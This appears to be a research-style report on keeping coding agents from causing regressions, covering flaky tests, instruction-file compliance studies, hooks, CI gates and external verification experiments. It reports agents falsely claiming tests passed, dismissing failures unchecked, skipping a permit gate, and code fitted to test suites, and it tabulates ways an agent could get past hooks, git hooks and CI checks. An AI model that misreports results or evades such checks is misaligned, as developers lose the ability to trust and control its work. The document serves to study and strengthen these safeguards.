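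A second group of failures began when a migration changed how the database recognised duplicate songs. The sample data file still relied on the old method, so the database rejected its songs. Song search then couldn't find a song that a test expected, a guessing game offered blank suggestions, and several pull requests failed at once. A quick check that loaded the sample data into the new database structure would have produced one clear error before the eight groups of browser tests started. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out problems like stale fixtures before blaming an agent for a failure.

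An agent would have been right to call these failures unrelated to its change. They weren't flaky, so rerunning the tests couldn't have made them pass. Running the tests on the code without the agent's change would have been more useful.

Of the night's 168 runs, 49 failed and 10 were cancelled. Those 59 runs cost about $60 of the $180 Meiklejohn spent on CI, and he estimates agents used about two million tokens chasing the failures. He didn't classify each failure, but they weren't all false alarms, since some came from an attempt to speed up the suite.

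In that attempt, an agent tried to run the migrations once and copy the finished database to all eight groups. But several old migrations failed when replayed from the beginning, and building the copy took about 11 minutes, nearly as long as a full CI run.

### Suites that existed before the agents

Three projects from 2026 gave agents a much better starting point. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling, the founder of the Ladybird browser, describes moving part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports on 16 agents that wrote, from scratch, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code.

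Their test suites feed whole programs into the software and check the output, so they work much like end-to-end tests without a web page.

| Project | Existing checks | Result | What the checks couldn't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's engine | 65,359 tests and the C++ version | No regressions | Whether the new code is well written |
| Bun | About a million assertions | 972 failing test files at first, none at the merge | Memory errors that no test triggers |
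| C compiler | Several compiler test suites and GCC, an established compiler | 99% of tests passed on most suites | Programs unlike those in the suites |

Ladybird had the strictest check. It used 52,898 tests from Test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of its own. Kling also required the Rust code to produce exactly the same bytecode, the instructions the engine runs, as the C++ code. He could therefore test the Rust code on any script on the web without knowing the right answer, and he browsed with both versions running side by side. This method can't find faults that the C++ code already had, because an exact copy reproduces them. Kling acknowledges that the Rust still reads like translated C++. Ladybird (2026) has since begun running Test262 on every pull request.

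Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The port replaced 535,496 lines of Zig code in 11 days. Agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 within two days of the first CI run. Platforms that had passed kept failing in later builds until the merge on 14 May.

The same suite hadn't prevented a long series of memory errors in the old version, even though a memory-error detector ran on every commit. Those errors were the main reason for the port. During the port, separate Claude reviewers found new memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. Prisma, which runs Bun in production, found that the port behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's own conditions, but says the parts outside Rust's automatic memory checks still need auditing.

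The C compiler shows most clearly what a test suite can miss. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the resulting compiler could build the Linux kernel. But Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, cites a report that the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. After Regehr had Codex fix 11 bugs, each tool ran about 200,000 more programs overnight without finding another mistranslation.

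Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, argues that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, and predicts that the compiler won't generalise well beyond them. Regehr's result is encouraging, since 11 repairs might not have been enough if the whole design had been fitted to the suite, but it covers only the part of C that his tools generate. Tests that only check for correct output can't show whether an optimisation does anything. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found at least one optimisation that appeared to have no effect.

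The contrast with Zabriskie doesn't prove that the existing suites caused the different results. The two ports had an old version to copy, but the redesigned festival page had no existing version that showed the right result. Kling directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts, and Sumner had at least two reviewers check each change. Sumner and Carlini also work for Anthropic, which makes the models they used. Successful projects may also be more likely to be written up publicly.

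Accounts of single projects are good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of how. For example, one page was broken even though 543 tests passed, so a passing suite doesn't guarantee a usable page. But these accounts can't show how often such failures happen, or what the same agents would have done with a different suite. Carlini's account of his compiler project comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added CI and stricter rules to keep such changes out. He doesn't count the breakages before or after, and he still lists frequent breakage among the compiler's limits.

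### What makes a suite a good guard

A test's most important property is probably independence from whoever wrote the code. On Zabriskie, agents decided both what a feature should do and what its test should expect. The expected results can instead come from a standard, an older version or a competing program. Willison (2026) argues that this kind of agent work is much less risky when there is a trusted implementation to compare against.

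Carlini used GCC in this way when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was probably in the second group, and the program could narrow it down by moving files back to GCC. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

A good test also checks the result a user wants, such as a saved post, and creates its own data so that other tests can't interfere. Both take little extra work when writing the test but are laborious to add to hundreds of existing tests.

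Speed matters because agents run tests many times. Carlini's agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, and each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own change broke something. If 16 agents each ran an independent 10%, together they would cover about 81% of the tests, so someone would still need to run the whole suite before a merge. Bun's suite included tests that took over a minute and others that started about 10,000 processes. Running many of them at once crashed the machine several times, even after Sumner limited their memory and processor use.

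A suite also has to give the same result each time it runs on unchanged code, which is difficult with end-to-end tests.

### How flaky tests mislead agents

Even slight flakiness can cause frequent false failures in a large suite. If each of 543 tests had a 0.1% chance of failing at random, about 42% of runs would have at least one false failure. If 5% of changes also caused a real regression, and the suite always caught it, only about 11% of failed runs would involve a regression. An agent that blamed every failed run on flakiness would be right nearly nine times out of ten, but it would let every regression through.

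If random failures affected only 1% of runs, 84% of failed runs would involve a regression, and the same excuse would usually be wrong. Flakiness therefore makes it much harder to judge agents that dismiss failures without checking, as they usually did on FeatureArc. With more random failures, more of their excuses would be true, but the agents would be no better at recognising regressions.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe a test that fails even though the code is correct. *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, an essay on tianpan.co, describes an agent that edits working code until a flaky test happens to pass, then credits its last edit. The agent might also abandon a correct change. The essay doesn't measure how often either happens, but engineers at Meta have seen something similar.

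*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta agent that proposed 1,589 repairs for failing tests in three months. Of 100 sampled review comments, 47 were about tests that were flaky or that someone had already fixed. One engineer wrote that the failure was "almost certainly a flaky test" and couldn't tell where the agent had got its idea. Meta then added a test run to confirm each failure before the agent starts. One extra run will miss some flaky tests, since a test that fails half the time has an even chance of failing again.

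*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on where and how the test runs. One of the study's datasets contains 86 end-to-end tests that had both passed and failed on the same commit.

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the change if any rerun passes. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) notes that rerunning tests is costly and may not reproduce the failure. Accepting a change after a single pass can also hide real faults. If a bug makes refunds fail half the time, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two reruns will pass.

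The essay on tianpan.co recommends giving the agent the result of a baseline run and keeping known flaky tests out of the results it sees. Google's repair agent, described earlier, also filters out known flaky tests. *Catching Developers in the Flow* reports that the agent's filters skipped 70% of about 2.6 million changes with failing tests, although the filters also exclude large changes and changes made by automated tools.

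Quarantining flaky tests, or setting them aside, stops the false alarms but leaves the behaviour they cover unguarded. Some of their failures may also be real. According to the tianpan.co essay, agents at the software company Kong worked on its 15 flakiest tests and found that two were exposing bugs in the product. It is therefore better to repair flaky tests than to quarantine them permanently. Meissner, in *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, describes a group of tests that had caused 60% of CI runs to fail. He removed the group, repaired it with help from AI and restored it three weeks later, after which it caused no failures on the main branch.

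## Do written rules and automatic blocks hold?

Written rules change how coding agents work, but agents often break them. Two controlled studies of instruction files found no clear effect on whether the finished code was correct. Automatic blocks more reliably stop the exact action they check for, but they miss everything else. There is less evidence on blocks, and much of it comes from one developer's project.

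### Rules and blocks

A written rule is text that the model reads, either in the request or in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads at the start of a session. The model may follow the rule, misread it or lose track of it. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which describes a framework for controlling agents, calls this approach "enforcement by persuasion". A block is a program that runs at a fixed point and can stop an action regardless of the model's output. A hook can reject an edit to a protected file, and a CI service can refuse a merge until the tests pass. A repository can also require a named person's approval for any change to its test files.

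*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar systems in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. One system's software enforced a maximum number of steps per phase, and no phase exceeded it. The other system stated its limit only in the prompts, and its writing phases often ran over, with one reaching 67 steps against a limit of 30. The comparison covers only 11 runs, and the systems also differed in other ways.

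### How often agents follow written rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from real projects. The researchers collected instruction files from 268 repositories, had a model write a script to check each suitable rule, and ran the scripts on commits that agents had made with those files in place. Of the 2,053 rules they could test this way, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. The average compliance rate was 59.8% overall, 63.6% for rules about how to write the code, and 49.2% for rules about testing.

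These figures are rough. Half the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results likely, although 86% of the rules with at least five commits were still at one extreme or the other. When the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, 27 didn't test what the rule required. The method also leaves out rules that can't be checked from the changed files in a commit, such as "Run the full test suite before you finish," which is probably the most useful rule against regressions.

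An agent may also follow a rule only because it would have done the same thing without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) separately scored the rules that go against what models do unprompted. Twelve models followed 72% to 86% of all rules but only 66% to 79% of these. The average gap was 5.8 points, but the opposing rules account for about half of the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 12 points. A model judge took part in most of the verdicts, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Rules against regressions often belong to the harder group. For instance, agents seldom do a baseline run before calling a failure pre-existing, so a rule requiring one would go against their habits.

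The wording of a rule also matters. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks. It required the comment `# @tracked` in every Python function that the agent added or changed. The comment did nothing for the task, so the agent had no other reason to write it. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

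| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Even the best combination broke this trivial rule in more than a fifth of sessions. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed it. The low score for "never" with Sonnet 5 doesn't show that bans generally fail, because the sentence was worded like a ban but required an action, and because Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence in each style.

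Real bans can do worse, at least when obeying them means giving up the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about contributions made with AI. None of the agents ever complied with a rule that required them to refuse the work or hand it over. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, but even when the researchers quoted the ban in the prompt, three of the agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time. Quoting worked much better for a rule that only added a step, disclosing the use of AI, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed 77% of the time. A ban on changing existing tests is easier to obey than the bans that failed, since an agent can usually follow it and still finish the task.

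Shortening or rearranging the file, which developers often do to improve compliance, may not help. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a similar marker comment. It found no detectable effect from the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position, splitting the instructions across several files, or adding a second file that contradicted the rule. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and splitting.

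Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each function the agent wrote had about 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment than the one before, although the decline was uneven and didn't appear in every task. McMillan hadn't planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. If it holds more widely, written rules are weakest late in a long job, when a hook would still run as it did at the start.

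### Better instructions and better code

An agent can follow its instructions and still produce code that is no more correct. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without instruction files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and model-written files lowered it by 2%, but either change could be due to chance. The model-written files also raised the cost by 23%.

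The files did change how the agents worked. Agents ran more tests when they had a file, and they used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. To succeed, an agent's code also had to pass every existing test that passed with the human fix, so a regression in any of those tests counted as a failure. If the extra testing had prevented many regressions, the success rate should have risen. The study doesn't report regressions separately, so a small reduction is still possible.

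*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect in 288 runs with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

A rule can work as intended and still weaken protection against regressions. In Khatri's study, the instruction file of opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning and 2.4 times with it, choosing narrower tests instead. These saved time but covered less of the old behaviour. The finding rests on four tasks, and nothing suggests that running the full suite less often led to more breakage.

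Orlanski and colleagues compared three prompts on SlopCodeBench. Their plain prompt only asked the agent to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. Of the two alternatives, one listed wasteful coding habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code.

| Model | Prompt | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
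| | Habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code still deteriorated as the agents extended it. Orlanski and colleagues reported an average decline of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits produced code that was cleaner at the end than at the beginning.

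The head start is still worth having. At 1.3 points per stage, GPT-5.5's 28-point reduction in average erosion equals about 20 stages of decline, and the longest problem in the benchmark has eight. However, cost per stage rose 12.1%, and correctness may have fallen. The share of stages passed fell by an average of 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 points with the plan, but part of that fall may be an artefact of using each model's best run for the plain-prompt figures.

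### What "do not modify tests" forbids

A rule can also fail because the agent obeys it too literally. Faros, a company that sells tools for comparing coding agents, ran six models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a model judge grade each patch against a checklist. Faros' *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* sorts the roughly 4,000 failed checklist items by cause. The largest group, 247 failures, came from agents misreading instructions or taking them too literally. Most of these involved one line in the harness's prompt, "DO NOT MODIFY: Tests, configuration files".

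The line was meant to stop agents from weakening tests to get their patches through. Many agents took it to mean that they shouldn't add tests either, which caused 52 failures in one project, the security scanner vuls. Some agents wrote good tests but left them in a temporary folder, where no CI service would run them. In another task, the request required updating a test of the maximum message size. The agent left the test unchanged, and it no longer tested anything.

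Faros has a commercial interest in showing that its judge finds such problems, and the group makes up only about 6% of all the failures. The judge's explanations are also a model's interpretations. The ambiguity is real, though, and using a stronger model didn't remove it. 63 of the failures came from Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the study. The agents' reading was arguably reasonable, since adding a case to a test file does modify the file.

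The instruction combines several actions that a developer would treat differently. A clearer version might be: "Add tests for new behaviour. Do not delete, skip or loosen an existing test. If the request makes one obsolete, leave it failing and explain why." Even clearer wording can't give an agent good judgement, though. In FixedBench, allowing agents to make no change mainly led them to leave more broken code unfixed.

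Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) sets out a workflow for agents whose jobs span many sessions. The first session turns the request into a list of features with test steps, and each later session works on one feature. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of such systems, the prompt for the later sessions includes the sentence "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

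This is more precise than the line in Faros' study, because it lets the agent add tests. It also forbids some legitimate work, such as updating the shop's old rounding test after the owner changes the rule. And the agent can still ignore it, however sternly it is worded. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the Anthropic team stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. This offers some protection, but less than denying the model permission to change the file.

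In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani recommends turning such a rule into a block after the first real failure. If an agent comments out a test, the developer adds a written rule against it and a pre-commit check that searches the changes for `.skip(` and `xit(`, two ways of skipping a test in JavaScript. The search will catch the usual methods but will miss a test that still runs but no longer checks anything.

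### Ways around a block

In Claude Code, a hook can run just before the agent uses a tool. The hook receives a description of the action, such as the file the agent wants to edit, and returns a number called an exit code. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, code 2 blocks the action and passes the reason back to the model, which can then try something else. Code 0 does not block the action.

Most other exit codes let the action go ahead. A script that crashes usually returns 1, so a broken hook normally blocks nothing unless the developer has changed the setting that controls this. This failure is easy to overlook because the agent keeps working as usual.

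A hook attached to the editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Anthropic suggests comparing the whole working folder with the last commit at the end of each turn, which catches changes however the agent made them. A project's settings file can also switch off all of a user's hooks, but not those an organisation manages centrally. An agent that can edit its own settings can therefore switch off most hooks.

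| Type of block | When it runs | How an agent could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | Around a tool call, or when the agent stops | Use a tool the hook doesn't cover, or change the settings |
| Git hook | Before a commit or push | Work in a copy without the hook, or use Git's option to skip it |
| Required CI check | Before a merge | Change the tests or the script that the check runs |
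| Required approval | Before a merge | Get a careless reviewer |

CI and required approval work best together. CI runs on a server that the agent doesn't control, and requiring approval for changes to tests and CI scripts stops the agent from changing what counts as a pass without anyone noticing. This protects the shared code only if the agent can't bypass the merge process. Anthropic recommends in its training material that everything an agent writes should arrive as a pull request, and that the agent should be unable to push directly to the main branch.

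### A check that proves too little

Even a block with no way around it may check the wrong thing. One example is Meiklejohn's hook for running Zabriskie's browser tests before a push, which requires only that they ran more recently than the latest commit. He added it after the agent claimed that the tests had passed, when the only recent run was an old one from a different branch. As Meiklejohn describes it, the rule amounts to this:

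```
before a push:
    if last_browser_run.time <= latest_commit.time:
        block "Run the browser tests first"
```

The rule checks only whether the test run is newer than the commit. If the suite runs at 10:05 and 80 tests fail, the rule still allows a push of a commit from 10:00.

The test run may also have used different code from what the agent pushes. Suppose the agent commits a broken festival page at 10:00, switches to the main branch, runs the tests there at 10:05 and switches back. The tests ran after the commit, but not on the broken page. This can also happen on a single branch. If the agent repairs the page after the commit, runs the tests and forgets to commit the repair, the tests pass on the repaired files but the agent pushes the broken ones. An earlier hook of Meiklejohn's had a similar fault, because it checked the files in the working folder instead of what the agent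 was about to push.

A better rule records what ran and how it ended:

```
after a browser run:
    save the commit, the result, whether the full suite ran,
        and whether any file differed from the commit

before a push of commit C:
    find the saved run for C
    block unless the full suite ran and passed,
        and no file differed from C
```

This version blocks the push if the record is missing. The test runner has to save the record itself, because an agent that can write to the file could enter a pass on its own. This version also requires more testing, because merging in other people's work creates a new commit and the whole suite has to run again.

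A required CI check solves most of these problems because the server fetches the exact commit, runs the tests and stores the result where the agent can't change it. The local hook then mainly serves to find failures sooner. Neither would have prevented the problems with the festival redesign, because its 543 tests actually passed.

### Fifty-two guardrails in two weeks

By his own count, Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails in the 14 days before 3 May 2026, each in response to something the agent had just done. One blocked edits on branches he had already merged, because the agent kept changing files there and the changes never went live. He had to write that guardrail four times. Another scanned for fixed colour codes that broke the app's dark mode. A third checked database migrations, after a migration deleted users' attendance records for bands that played twice in a day.

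Over the same fortnight, the number of incidents in his log rose:

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | 22 | 34 |
| Agent claimed something worked when it didn't | 11 (50%) | 16 (47%) |
| High severity | 9 (41%) | 11 (32%) |

We can't conclude from the log that the guardrails failed, because Meiklejohn doesn't say how many changes the agent made. If it made 40 in the first week and 80 in the second, the rate of incidents per change would have fallen from 55% to 43%, even though the number of incidents rose from 22 to 34. Meiklejohn also decides which failures are notable enough to record, and he was probably looking for them more carefully once he was writing several guardrails a day.

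The direction of cause is also unclear. Because each guardrail followed an incident, a bad week would produce more guardrails even if every one of them worked. Every week had new guardrails, so there was no week without them for comparison, and Meiklejohn used four configurations of the model during the period. The rise could also be due to chance. If the incidents were independent and the true rate hadn't changed, a gap this large would occur about one time in seven.

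A fairer test would take each guardrail separately and count the failures it was meant to prevent, per change, before and after Meiklejohn added it. His impression is that each hook works for its specific kind of failure, but the agent then fails in some other way. The log is consistent with that. False claims of success stayed at about half of the incidents, and few of the guardrails he lists could have prevented one. The closest was a required pull request template with a checkbox for a screenshot of the change working. Because the agent ticks the box itself, this was still a written rule, and the agent ignored it.

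### The permit gate

Meiklejohn had removed his most elaborate block on 21 April. It required every pull request to Zabriskie to have a permit file that listed the parts of the code it would change, its risk level and the tests that supported it. Riskier changes also needed a proof file, which a script produced by running those tests. A required CI check compared these files with the actual change.

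The gate didn't work well at first. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, counts nine times that agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it. A hook that checked for the permit before a push didn't help much, because someone had to install it in every copy of the repository and the agents didn't. After one later fix, the hook regenerated the proof file on each push and then rejected the push because a file had changed, so nobody could push.

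On 14 April, with the gate finally working, the app went blank during a concert that users were following live. An agent had added a heart animation that crashed nearly every page as soon as it finished loading. The pull request had a valid permit and passing tests, but the tests checked the page only while it was loading. Reverting the change through a pull request would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the gate and the other CI checks, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and rolled back three releases directly on the hosting service.

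Catching the fault required a different test, so he added one that fails whenever a page reports an uncaught error. The delay was a design problem. Rolling back to a version that has already run in production is less risky than releasing a new one, so it doesn't need the same checks. Anthropic's training material recommends making rollback a single command and rehearsing it more than any other step in the release process.

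A week later, Meiklejohn checked what the gate had caught (*The Tax on the Happy Path*, 2026). It had blocked a pull request four times in about 100 CI runs, each time because a test failed, and the ordinary test jobs had failed on the same pull requests for the same reason. The checks unique to the gate, on scope and level of risk, had never blocked anything.

The gate added work because every merge from the main branch made the proof out of date, so the agent had to rerun the same tests before CI ran them again. In a busy week, that could happen five or six times on one branch. Meiklejohn concluded that a gate has to catch failures that other checks miss, and that passing it has to cause less trouble than the failures it prevents.

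Removing the scope check was reasonable, although 100 runs without a violation are too few to show that it was useless. The true violation rate could still be as high as 3%. The check may also have discouraged agents from straying outside their declared scope, but that probably didn't matter much, because the author of each change also wrote the permit and could declare whatever scope the change needed.

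### What a machine can check

A machine can check a constraint stated as a fact about files, commands or test results. Most rules that guard against regressions have one part a machine can check and another that needs judgement.

| Rule | What a machine can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delete or skip tests | Whether every test that ran before still runs | Whether a test had become obsolete |
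| Don't loosen tests | Whether an older test file changed | Whether the new expected result is right |
| Run the tests before finishing | Whether the full suite passed on this commit | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Don't call a failure pre-existing without proof | Whether the test also fails on the starting code | Whether the request called for the new behaviour |
| Change only what the task needs | Whether the changed files are on an approved list | Whether each edit in those files was necessary |
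| Report honestly | Whether a claim about tests matches the record | Whether "the page works" is true |

The division between written rules and automatic blocks isn't fixed. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from real files and obtained a working script for 4,123 of them (28%), though their manual checks suggest that this share is too high. They could look only at commits, which don't show whether an instruction like "Run the linter" was followed. A hook can inspect the command and its result, or run the linter itself.

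Once a person has made a judgement, it can sometimes also become an automatic check. No program could have told from the festival redesign alone that its cards were supposed to open a page, but once someone writes the missing click test, that test can catch any later change that breaks the link.

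## How much do outside checks recover?

Outside checks recover part of what coding agents lose, and they recover more when they tell the agent which test failed. In the BOBA-Bench chains, telling agents only that verification had failed raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. In another experiment, a tool that points agents to the tests their edits could break cut the number of broken tests by 72%, but nearly all of the reduction came from two tasks. Language models that review code without test results are mostly too unreliable to decide what to merge.

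### Telling the agent which tests to run

Alonso and colleagues released TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development) in March 2026. It maps the code in a Python project to the tests that depend on it, so the agent can run those tests before submitting its changes.

1. The tool parses every file and records each file, function, class and test as a point in a graph.
2. It adds links for function calls, imports and inheritance between classes.
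3. It links tests to the code they exercise, mainly by name, so `test_tax.py` goes with `tax.py`. If several files fit, it picks one in a nearby folder.
4. It scores the tests that a change to each file could affect and writes the result to a text file that the agent can search.

A short instruction then tells the agent to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. The score combines the type of link with the tool's confidence in it:

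score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

| How the test depends on the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Reaches it through one to three function calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If an agent edits the shop's tax function, a test of that function scores 0.965, and a test of the checkout, which calls the function, scores 0.658. By default the tool selects at most 50 tests. It reads the code without running it, so it misses dependencies that arise only at runtime.

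Alonso and colleagues tried the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model they compressed to run on consumer hardware. In a third set of runs, they gave the agent no map and only told it to write tests before code.

| | No help | Told to work test-first | Given the test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
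| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The test-level rate fell by 70%, but the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. The share of patches that broke something rose from 30% to about a third, because the agent with the map produced 12 fewer patches. Both regression rates exclude empty patches. Alonso and colleagues interpret the extra empty patches as the agent holding back when the map showed a risk. That is possible, but they don't show that the map caused the increase in empty patches.

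In the published results for individual tasks, two tasks account for 96% of the reduction in broken tests, which explains how one rate could fall so far while the other didn't. The agent broke 407 fewer tests with the map. Of these, 310 came from one task in the astronomy library astropy, where the patch broke 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. Another 80 came from a second astropy task, where the agent with the map submitted nothing.

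The harm from the test-first instruction is just as concentrated. Five patches in that group broke every pass-to-pass test for their tasks. The four of those tasks named in the paper account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. On two of the four, the agent without help had produced no patch to compare. These four and the first astropy task make up the paper's list of severe cases. When the tasks on that list are excluded, the regression rates are 1.8% without help, 1.6% with the test-first instruction and 1.7% with the map.

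Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results is unfair to a tool meant to prevent disasters. But it does show that the experiment, which ran each task once, is evidence about a few disasters and provides little evidence about ordinary regressions. The researchers suggest that the test-first instruction crowded useful code out of the small model's limited context and encouraged bigger edits. They may be right, but five tasks can't establish this, and they caution that stronger models may behave differently. In a second experiment with a different model and 25 tasks, no patch broke anything with or without the tool, so it provides no further evidence about regressions.

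Other systems choose the tests differently. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Agentless records which tests pass before the change, asks a model which of them are relevant, and rejects any patch that makes one of those fail. This can let a regression through if the model leaves out the test that would catch it, or reject a good patch if the model picks an irrelevant test. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gives the agent relevant regression tests at the start. In one run, the agent ran them right after its first patch and found cases the patch had broken.

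### One message that the work failed

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an outside check still helps an agent when it reveals only that something failed. They reran their 280 chains of 20 requests. Whenever a submission failed a hidden test for the current or an earlier request, the agent got one extra round before the next request. It received the current request again in a new conversation, with a message that external verification had failed and an instruction not to touch the test files. The agent wasn't told which test had failed or why. The last request in each chain got no extra round.

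| Model | Completed alone | Completed with the message | Gain in points | Regression alone | Regression with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 22.1 | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 16.1 | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 12.1 | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 8.9 | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 7.1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
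| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 7.1 | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 6.4 | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 3.9 | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 2.9 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 1.1 | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Mean | 50.6% | 59.4% | 8.8 | 35.4% | 40.8% |

Seven of the ten gains are larger than chance would explain. The three that aren't belong to the three GPT models.

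The share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Four of the ten increases are clear, and the rest could be chance. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the rise to the new conversation, because the agent has to repair code it doesn't remember writing. Extra rounds also mean extra edits, and nobody checked a repair until the agent had finished the next request.

Five models also did the experiment with each chain in a single conversation. A chain counted as complete if every request passed, after a repair if necessary. All five models gained 8 to 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 15.4 points and GPT-6 Astra 16.1, far more than in new conversations, while Fable 5 and Kimi K3 gained about the same either way. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured completion differently and only the single-conversation one allowed a repair of the last request. It still suggests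 sending a failure back to the conversation that produced it.

In those single conversations, agents repaired 29% to 45% of silent misses after one message. On the next request, they failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Agents are more likely to repair easier mistakes, and easier requests may follow those mistakes, so the repair itself probably explains only part of the difference.

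### Repeating the message or naming the test

Additional messages bring diminishing gains. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its misses after one bare message, 44% after three, and 54% after eight. Kimi K3 repaired 31%, 48%, and 59% after the same numbers of messages. A single message naming the failing tests brought both models to about 46%, roughly what three bare messages achieved.

In new conversations, naming the tests made a bigger difference. Results are available for two models.

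| Share of misses repaired | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One bare message | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Four bare messages | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| One message naming the failing tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |

The tests stayed hidden, so the agents saw only their names. An agent can still infer a good deal from a name such as `test_refund_after_gift_card`. In an ordinary project, the agent can also read the test and its error message, which should make the code easier to repair but also makes it easier to fit to a faulty test.

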